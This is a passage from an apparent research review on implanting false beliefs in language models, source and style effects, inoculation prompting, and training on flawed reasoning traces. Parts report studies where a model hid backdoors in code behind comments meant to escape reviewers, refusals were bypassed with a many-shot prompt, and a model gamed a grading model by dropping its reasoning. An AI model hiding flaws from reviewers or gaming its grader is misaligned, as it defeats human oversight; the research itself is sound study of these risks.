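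The researchers developed their procedure on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which also showed the strongest beliefs. Some Gemma and Qwen models scored about 20% lower on the harder tests. The method therefore works across model families, but the Llama results may overstate how well it would work on a model it wasn't tuned for.

### Whether the old knowledge survives

A model trained to output 450°F as the temperature bakers use may have lost the correct figure, 350°F, or may still store it without using it. Low-rank adaptation doesn't permanently erase anything, because subtracting the correction it adds to the weights restores the original model exactly. But the fine-tuned model always runs with that correction in place, so the old fact could still be inaccessible to it. Slocum and colleagues found that even a rank-one correction, the simplest possible, could implant strong beliefs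 if they trained for ten passes instead of one.

For some claims, the model can clearly still recall the truth. The gravity model recognised the true law when asked to look for errors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a version of the "ignore" comment claim, which said that reviewers never read code below such a comment. When instructed to hide a backdoor, a deliberate security flaw, in the code it wrote, the model sometimes placed one of these comments above its code. Yet in context comparison it almost always recognised the claim as false. Putting the claim in the prompt instead had the same effect on its code, so a model can act on a claim in this way without deeply believing it.

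Other results suggest that old knowledge can become hard to reach. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong instructions for four dangerous activities, including making the poison ricin. When they then got past its refusals with a long prompt containing 400 examples of forbidden answers, the model almost always gave the wrong instructions. This is useful for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the model had lost the correct instructions, because the prompt pushed it to answer but contained nothing to indicate that the instructions it had learned were wrong.

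Further training on mathematical reasoning didn't weaken the implanted beliefs either. That shows the beliefs are stable, but math training contains nothing that would help a model recover the original facts. Wang and colleagues note that other methods for removing knowledge often leave it in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can bring it back. They suggest holding their own method to a stricter standard, which is that a model can't tell implanted falsehoods from true beliefs even after being trained to.

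*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem of finding out what a model believes, because researchers have to check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods as any other. The model could still be playing a role, or its answer could change with the context. The paper suggests that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its subject than on how the model acquired it. The difference between the Kansas vote and the law of gravity fits this view.

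Researchers could test whether the old facts survive by implanting 100 false claims in a model, fine-tuning it to give the true answers to 50 of them, and then testing it on the other 50. If it output that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment by 59% to 41%, and neither round of fine-tuning had included that result, it must have retained the result from pretraining. If it gave wrong answers, the test would be harder to interpret, because the second round might have taught the model only 50 separate corrections. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned the real results would show how many of the other 50 answers it could guess.

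## Whether the source or framing of a text changes what is learned

A synthetic document about cakes might credit a baking temperature to a culinary institute, or it might be a chatty blog post that mentions the temperature. A researcher can also add a warning that the whole document is made up. The table shows three things that can accompany a claim, using the false claim that heavier pendulum bobs swing faster as an example.

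| What accompanies the claim | Example | What a careful reader does |
|---|---|---|
| A source | "According to the *Clockmakers' Gazette*, heavier bobs swing faster." | Considers how often the *Gazette* has been right |
| A style of wording | The claim in the style of a laboratory report, or in misspelt slang | Treats careful writing as a weak sign of careful checking |
| A condition | "Suppose, for this exercise, that heavier bobs swing faster." | Reasons from the claim during the exercise, then drops it |

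### Sources with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which source to rely on. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with aliases made of random strings. Some documents defined an alias, for instance by stating that xyz is Cleopatra. Others contained questions and answers about the person, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

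Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. After fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters on this text, the researchers trained it on definitions alone for a set of new aliases. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

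Gradients may explain how a tag can do this. Training on a definition moves the parameters a small step η against the gradient of the definition's loss, g(d). If g(q) is the gradient for a related question, the step changes the loss on that question by approximately

−η × g(d) · g(q)

Learning a definition also improves the model's answer when the gradients for the definition and the answer point in similar directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, the model learns the words of the definition but its answer hardly changes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on the new definitions. They don't know what causes the alignment.

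The model sometimes relied on the tag too much. When the reliable tag marked correct definitions for 95% of its aliases, the model made more use of that tag's few wrong definitions than of the unreliable tag's few correct ones, even though the questions and answers in the training text contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones.

Another result casts doubt on whether the model had learned trust at all. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. Learned distrust of the unreliable tag can't explain this difference. When the researchers combined the two stages of training, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

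In this experiment, a source is reliable if it agrees with the other training documents. As with truthful personas, a source that agreed with widespread errors would count as reliable too.

### Formal wording

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether writing style affects which of two conflicting facts a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two incompatible sets of facts about each. One set appeared in five biographies in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five biographies in another style, such as a novel's. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all ten biographies of each person, then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability. A model with no preference would favor each style's version 50% of the time.

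| Styles compared | Facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal, correctly spelt text. The style of the test sentences doesn't explain this, because the model still favoured newspapers over novels (64.8%) when the test sentences imitated a novel. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in one family of models, Pythia, and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

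Like pair accuracy, these scores don't show how large the leads were. Formal text may also be easier to learn from, whether or not a model treats it as more reliable. Models learned facts faster from text in newspaper and scientific styles even when no other text contradicted those facts.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies in a neutral style supported one group's version of the facts. The model then also favoured that group's version for people who had no extra biographies. It learned to do this even when two sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

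The same method changed the model's preference between styles. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the extra biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels nine times as often as newspapers. Agreement with other text can therefore change the preference, but the researchers didn't run a pretraining experiment to test whether it produced the preference in the first place.

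### Why famous names made little difference

Slocum and colleagues wrote three versions of their synthetic documents, one naming well-known people and institutions, one naming believable fictional ones, and one with all names and affiliations removed. Training on each version implanted the false claims about equally strongly. This seems to conflict with the results on sources and style, but there are at least three ways to reconcile the findings.

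First, some sources in the other two experiments contradicted each other or were repeatedly wrong, which gave the model a reason to distinguish between sources. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the documents supported the same claim. A careful reader of thousands of documents that agreed might also pay little attention to the names in each one.

Second, changing the names did not change the style, so a textbook chapter that cites an invented institute still reads like a textbook chapter. Belief was weaker after the text was rewritten in everyday wording, which may reflect the preference for formal text.

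Third, belief may have been too high for a small effect to show. In the newspaper and novel comparison, newspapers were favored over novels at odds of about 1.8 to 1. If a good source multiplied the odds of belief by 1.8, a claim with a belief rate of 50% would rise to 64%, but one already at 98% would rise only to 98.9%.

A direct test would divide the training documents between two rival claims, with famous institutions supporting one and unknown institutions supporting the other, then repeat the test with the institutions swapped. If reputation matters when claims conflict, the model should favour whichever claim the famous institutions support.

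### Warnings that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying the document was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and listed the parts that were wrong. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false, so they could understand the warnings.

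The training loss may explain this, because predicting 450°F in a sentence about baking cakes still lowers the loss on each document. The model could learn to make this prediction only after a warning, but little in the training text penalises it for doing so elsewhere.

Telling the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned it on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that described the false account, stated that it was false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed this prompt after training, the model didn't believe even the plausible claims. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents was less effective. It prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on context comparison, but it didn't completely prevent belief in the other claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the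 false account as part of a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used a similar effect to control which behaviours models learn. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

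The researchers call this inoculation, because asking for an unwanted trait during training makes the model show less of it later. They suggest that it works by making the trait less surprising. At each position in the text, gradient descent raises the score of the actual next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, so that 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Because the instruction already makes the word likely, training raises its score about 20 times less.

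If this is right, only an instruction that produces the trait should work. Tan and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the harmful answers, as did adding a description of the flawed code. A similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect.

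In another experiment, the researchers first taught a smaller model to write in capitals when its prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when its prompt called it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations inoculated the model only if it had already learned them.

A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes an experiment in which training encouraged playful and brief responses. When the researchers told the model to be brief during training, it later kept almost all of the playfulness but hardly any of the brevity. They also found a case of over-inoculation, where an instruction produces too much of a trait and training then reduces it.

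An inoculated model may still have learned the trait. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out harmful answers on other subjects after training, although the researchers had never trained with it. They can't fully explain this. Inoculated models also went on writing insecure code without any special prompt, so the general instruction had limited how far the behaviour spread but hadn't removed it.

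Inoculation resembles the instruction to pretend, since both are requests for what the training text contains. Surprise alone does not easily explain the result of Slocum and colleagues' longer warning. The warning summarized the false account, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict, yet the models still came to believe the plausible claims. Making a claim predictable may not be enough to prevent belief unless the prompt also instructs the model to adopt the claim temporarily.

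### A condition that turns a belief on

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Sutradhar and Roger, uses a condition for the opposite purpose, to try to make a single model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger generated documents about many false facts, put each document's fact in a tag before it, and calculated the loss only on the document. They then tested the model, Qwen3-8B, with new facts in the tag.

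A careful reader would reason from such a premise but say that it was one. The original model did much the same. When it used a fact from the tag, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to stop doing this, so their belief rate is stricter than that of other studies and counts only answers that use the fact without citing the prompt. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the trained model reasoned, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995".

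On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The number of documents per fact stayed the same, so models trained on more facts also saw more text. But in a separate test with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32, so the variety of facts probably matters more than the amount of text.

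These headline rates probably overstate the method's success. An appendix gives rates of about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000 for answers that never cite the prompt, so the headline rates may include answers that do cite it. The same language model also wrote the training and test facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, mostly learned to follow the tag openly. It used the facts in about 90% of its answers but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%.

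The beliefs were also weaker under pushback than those from ordinary fine-tuning. In one test, the user asked about the false fact and then objected twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The trained model still asserted it at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, determined whether the condition confined the beliefs. At the lowest rate the researchers tried, the model believed the false facts only when they were in the tag. At two and four times that rate, it also believed them without the tag. This may help explain why Slocum and colleagues' warnings failed. They trained on 40,000 documents about one claim, while Sutradhar and Roger used at most about 500 per fact, which made Sutradhar and Roger's model less likely to learn each fact independently of the tag.

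### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. A second language model graded the responses, including their reasoning, and rewarded only those that treated the fact as true and never cited the tag or the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of ordinary fine-tuning on some tests.

The reward is almost the same as the definition of the belief rate, so the improvement is hard to interpret. The model could have come to believe the facts more deeply, or it could have learned not to mention the tag. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and their failed attempts show how easily it arises. In one run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0, but this was not evidence of belief because its responses contained almost no reasoning in which the judge could find a mention of the tag.

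They therefore also looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations, using a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix J that approximates how that layer's activations h affect the activations of the final layer. The model's usual output step can then turn the product Jh into scores for words. These scores show which words the activations tend to make more likely, even if the model never writes them.

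The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact in the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
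| Fine-tuned on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained with facts in the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained with facts in the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's activations differ clearly between true and false facts. In the model trained with the tag, this difference almost disappears, even for facts it had never seen. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the change wasn't caused by the original lens failing after fine-tuning.

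The absence of words for falsehood is still weak evidence of belief. Training also lowered the count for false statements in the prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so some of the change is a general loss of scepticism about the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which facts the model would defend (correlation 0.03), and the model gave way in more than half of the push-back conversations even though the lens showed almost no sign of doubt. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, meaning that the model gave up facts more often when its activations pointed towards words for falsehood.

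## Training on wrong reasoning

A worked solution contains factual claims, as false documents do, but it also demonstrates a method, and it can mix correct steps with mistakes. Language models often write out such steps before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers fine-tune models on these traces to teach them to produce their own.

Developers usually keep only the traces that end in the right answer, because a program can check an answer much more easily than it can check the steps. This filter can discard good reasoning and keep bad reasoning. The table shows three faults in solutions to one problem: Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, one bag tears, and half of its sugar spills. How much sugar is left? The correct answer is 21 kilos.

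| Fault | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer after mostly sound steps | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 kilos per bag. 6 ÷ 2 = 3 kilos spill. The torn bag keeps 3. The total is 3 × 3 + 3 = 12. | 12 |
| Right answer after unsound steps | Three bags are whole, so three kilos are gone. 24 − 3 = 21. | 21 |
| Steps unrelated to the problem | A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and 1 of white. 2 + 1 = 3. | 21 |

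A filter that checks only answers would keep the two useless traces and discard the one with three correct steps out of four. The two useless traces are invented, but the third is a published example from *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether such discarded traces can teach a model anything.

### Wrong answers that beat human solutions

Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or solutions written by people. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), which has no human-written solutions.

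The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. In the "four examples" column, the model had four solved problems in its prompt but no fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Untrained | Untrained, four examples | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Countdown | 0 | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
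| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 0 | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 69 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 0 | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Gemma scored 11 points higher on GSM8K after training on wrong-answer traces than after training on human solutions, and Llama scored 20 points higher. Wrong-answer traces also did better than human solutions on a programming test, where the wrong programs ran but failed at least one check. On Countdown, right-answer traces worked far better than wrong-answer ones. The same model had written both sets, so correctness mattered there.

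Each fine-tuned score is the highest that the model reached during training, so all of the scores are biased upward. Llama's best score on MATH was higher with wrong-answer traces than with human solutions (23% versus 19%), but its average score was lower (15% versus 17%). The small advantage of wrong-answer traces for Gemma on MATH is more reliable. Over five training runs, Gemma averaged 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 16.2% with human solutions.

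### Familiar wording and partly sound steps

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that traces from a related model resemble what the smaller model would write, which makes them easier to learn from. Gemma 2 2B started with a training loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. The other is that wrong-answer traces contain many correct steps.

To test the effect of familiar wording, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human solutions to the MATH problems while keeping the same logical steps. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B's from 30% to 37%. The 9B model scored higher after training on the paraphrases than after training on the right-answer traces (34%).

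The paraphrasing may have changed more than the wording. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with a "Final Answer" line in the format the test prompt requires, and the human solution has no such line. The paraphrases were also only slightly more predictable to the model (perplexity 3.87 versus 4.00). Adding the same final line to the original human solutions would show how much of the gain came from the format.

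A low training loss also doesn't reliably show how much a model learns from a text. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared traces from the models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Training on the DeepSeek traces gave a much lower loss but worse scores on reasoning tests.

There is stronger evidence that correct steps matter. Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 27B to write solutions in which every step was wrong. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons four gallons need. The flawed solution multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons, later divided by a cube root, and gave 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed flawed solutions like this one with solutions that reached the right answer, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the mixture.

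| Share of completely flawed traces | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training only on flawed traces left the model scoring below the 12% it got before training, while training on ordinary wrong-answer traces raised its score to 19%. Both sets came from the same larger model, had no correct final answers and started with almost the same loss. The 11-point difference is most likely because many steps in the ordinary traces were sound.

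A small check by hand supports this. Six of ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma 2 27B had only minor problems, and four of its ten right-answer traces had faulty reasoning. One of those four counted the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times and missed the other six, but still reached the correct answer of nine. The two datasets therefore differed less in the quality of their reasoning than their labels imply.

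The same doubt applies to a more surprising result from *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical traces with either right or wrong answers. Both versions averaged 53.5% on mathematics tests, but on general reasoning tests the version trained on wrong-answer traces scored 66.2% and the version trained on right-answer traces scored 51.4%. Another language model classified the errors in 3,660 wrong traces, putting 2,599 under "Evaluation System" and only 27 under calculation. If "Evaluation System" refers to how answers were marked, many of the "wrong" traces may have contained no mathematical mistake.

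### Traces from the wrong maze

Natural-language steps are hard to check automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search algorithm called A*. The algorithm keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. From cell (1, 3) to a goal at (2, 5), for example, h is 1 + 2 = 3. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest score, adds its free neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

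Each line of a trace records one operation, with the cell's coordinates and both costs. A program replays the operations and rejects a trace if, for instance, it enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list, or leads to a path that differs from the model's final answer.

The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In the "swapped" training sets, each maze had another maze's trace but kept its own correct path. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which the model's path legally reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while caves and random-wall mazes can have them.

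| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

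The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet they matched or beat the models trained on correct ones in almost every comparison. A second pair of random-wall models, with different starting weights, showed the same pattern. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve performance without meaning anything about the problem.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them restored it. The researchers take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture can't distinguish the traces that will help it find the path from those that won't, whereas one trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore them.

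Training on paths alone gave only 10%, which suggests that the models did not ignore the traces. Even a trace from the wrong maze probably helps because it contains thousands of tokens about which cells are neighbours and how far apart cells are. A model that starts from random weights has to learn this from its training data. The extra tokens may also give the model more computation before it answers.

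The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written in English, and the results fit the idea that the traces taught basic facts about grids.

| Training text | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

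Training on swapped traces raised the score on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on correct paths without any traces raised it to 99.7%, so the gain came from the paths. On depth-first mazes, correct traces added 21 points to the score for paths alone, while swapped traces added nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues caution that Qwen3 may have seen maze problems in pretraining and may have needed only to learn how to present its answer.

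### What reinforcement learning repaired

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning might correct what a model learned from bad traces. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using OLMo 2 1B and solutions from GSM8K. They studied a similar model's mistakes, then wrote a program to plant six of them in correct solutions.

In one solution, 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. The program could introduce a miscalculation (6 × 2 = 10.4), an invented number (8 × 2), a wrong operation (12 × 3 × 2), a number from the wrong place (2 × 3/2), an extra step (6 × 2 × 6) or a missing step (12 × 3). It changed either the first or the last equation and carried the error through to the end. In other versions, the researchers restored the right answer after wrong steps or put a wrong answer after correct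 steps. Combining these variations with different shares of corrupted solutions produced 361 training sets, including one with no corrupted solutions.

After fine-tuning, the model went through Group Relative Policy Optimization, the same kind of reinforcement learning that Valmeekam and colleagues used. The model makes several attempts at each problem, here eight, and a program checks their final answers. Each attempt then gets a value

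A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of the eight attempts are right, those two get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing about which attempts to prefer, so it must already succeed occasionally for this training to work.

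Misra and colleagues counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6% of problems after fine-tuning on clean solutions, and 13.8% on average after fine-tuning only on corrupted ones. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 60% regardless of the share of corrupted solutions. With the worst corrupted set, the model had solved almost none of the problems, 43.6 points behind the clean set, but after reinforcement learning the largest remaining gap was 1.8 points. This recovery suggests that the bad solutions had not destroyed the model's ability to do the mathematics.

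The scores can't show whether the planted errors disappeared from the steps, because neither the reward nor the test depended on the steps. In the maze study, the same kind of training raised one model's score on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Misra and colleagues therefore show that reinforcement learning corrected the answers, which is less than their title claims.

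They also replaced the GSM8K solutions with eight three-line examples of addition with made-up results, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning on the real problems, the model that had started with these examples scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the one that had started with clean GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for one that went straight to reinforcement learning.

Nobody could learn to add from those eight examples, but they showed where to put the steps and the answer. This mattered because the test accepted an answer only if it followed a fixed marker. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, the model without any fine-tuning solved 80.1%, and the other models scored less than ten points higher. The model without fine-tuning could evidently solve most of the problems already, but seldom produced an acceptable answer in its first two attempts.

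### Better scores and the content of the traces

In these results, scores rose over the untrained model's after training on wrong traces, so something in the training helped. This doesn't show that the content of the traces is irrelevant. The improvement could have come from the format, the correct final answers or the sound steps, and the model may have had some of the ability from the start.

Llama's scores on GSM8K help to separate these possibilities. Four examples in the prompt raised its score from 4% to 39% without changing any weights, so at least 35 points reflect an ability it already had. Fine-tuning on human solutions did not raise the score further. Fine-tuning on wrong-answer traces added another 20 points, which is harder to attribute to format, although hundreds of examples may teach a format more thoroughly than four. In Countdown, the researchers kept only wrong traces whose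 final expression followed the rules, so a model could learn to use each number once even from expressions that missed the target.

A better test changes only the content and includes a model trained without traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the maze researchers, ran such a test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a salt marsh's manatees. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. In the "partly scrambled" set, the tokens in roughly the first 30% of each trace's sentences were in random order. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

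| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Partly scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on irrelevant traces gave a score of 81.7%, compared with 87.6% for training without traces. Most of the 81.7% came from short problems, which a model can solve without writing out any steps. On the long problems, only the models trained on relevant traces did clearly better than guessing. The scrambled traces were unreadable at the start, but they still contained the right names and numbers.

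The argument therefore fails as a general claim, but a trace can still be useful without being a valid derivation. Isolated mistakes may do little harm because, like the random errors in Krestnikov's corpora, they follow no common rule that a model could learn.

### Right answers without sound steps

A model can also produce unsound steps when its training text has no faults. On problems with 23 operations, the model trained only on correct traces gave 2,376 right answers out of 4,096, and 750 of those followed an invalid trace. About half of the 750 traces had no grammar or arithmetic errors, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to notice anything wrong.

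Luck accounts for some of these answers. On 2,470 problems, the model did not give both a valid trace and a right answer, and answering zero to all of them would get about 370 right. A step can also use the wrong quantity and still give the right result if the two quantities happen to be equal. Puduppully and colleagues add that an invalid trace doesn't rule out sound reasoning inside the network, because the written steps may not record what the network computed.

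These studies mostly measure whether models reach right answers. The random-wall model trained on swapped traces learned a good deal about finding paths through unseen mazes, but nothing in its output suggests that it can carry out an A* search. The corresponding model trained on Wilson mazes solved 85% of Kruskal mazes but almost none with random walls, so even its skill at finding paths transferred only to similar mazes.

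The scores also don't show whether a model learned to treat the mistakes in its training text as correct. Misra and colleagues could test this by fine-tuning a model on a single planted error, such as multiplying where the solution should divide, and then applying reinforcement learning. They could then show the model two solutions to a new problem, one correct and one with the same error, and ask which is right. If the model solved such problems correctly but chose the faulty solution, reinforcement learning would have corrected its answers but not its judgement of which method is right.

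## Effects beyond the facts that were trained

A model uses the same parameters to answer questions about cakes, dwarf planets and Harry Potter, so training it on a false claim about cakes can change its answers on other subjects. Experimenters want some of these changes. For example, a model trained on the claim that bakers use very hot ovens should also predict that bakers have higher energy bills. Other changes have no logical connection to the training documents.

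### Neighbouring beliefs

One researcher used a probe to look for both kinds of change in two Llama 3 models, with three and eight billion parameters. Each copy of a model learned one false claim from synthetic documents. The claims were the wrong cake instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. For each claim, the researcher tested 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated statements. The table shows the average change in the probe's estimate of how likely the statements are to be true.

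| Model and claim | The claim itself | Statements it supports | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3B, mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 8B, cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the larger model, only the claim about mathematics clearly affected its neighbours, though unrelated statements also moved less than in the smaller model.

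It isn't always a failure when a related belief doesn't change. For example, the dwarf planet was supposed to make it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, but someone could fully believe in the planet and still doubt that. The probability of the planet itself also had little room to rise, because the probe already put it at 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one.

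Statements whose probabilities began near 0 or 1 changed the most. The researcher concluded that extreme confidence in a belief doesn't prevent training from changing it. But some supported statements that began with a high probability became less likely, although the false claim gives no reason for this. The drop looks more like a general weakening of the distinction between true and false than an inference from the claim.

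The blurring is directly visible in 40 simple true and false statements, such as ones about the location of the Great Wall of China. The larger model assigned the true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than the false ones before training on the false claims, and 0.67 to 0.78 higher afterwards. Nearly all of this drop came from lower probabilities for the true statements. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. Narrow subject matter may therefore cause some of the blurring, whether or not the text is false.

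### Surprising words in unrelated answers

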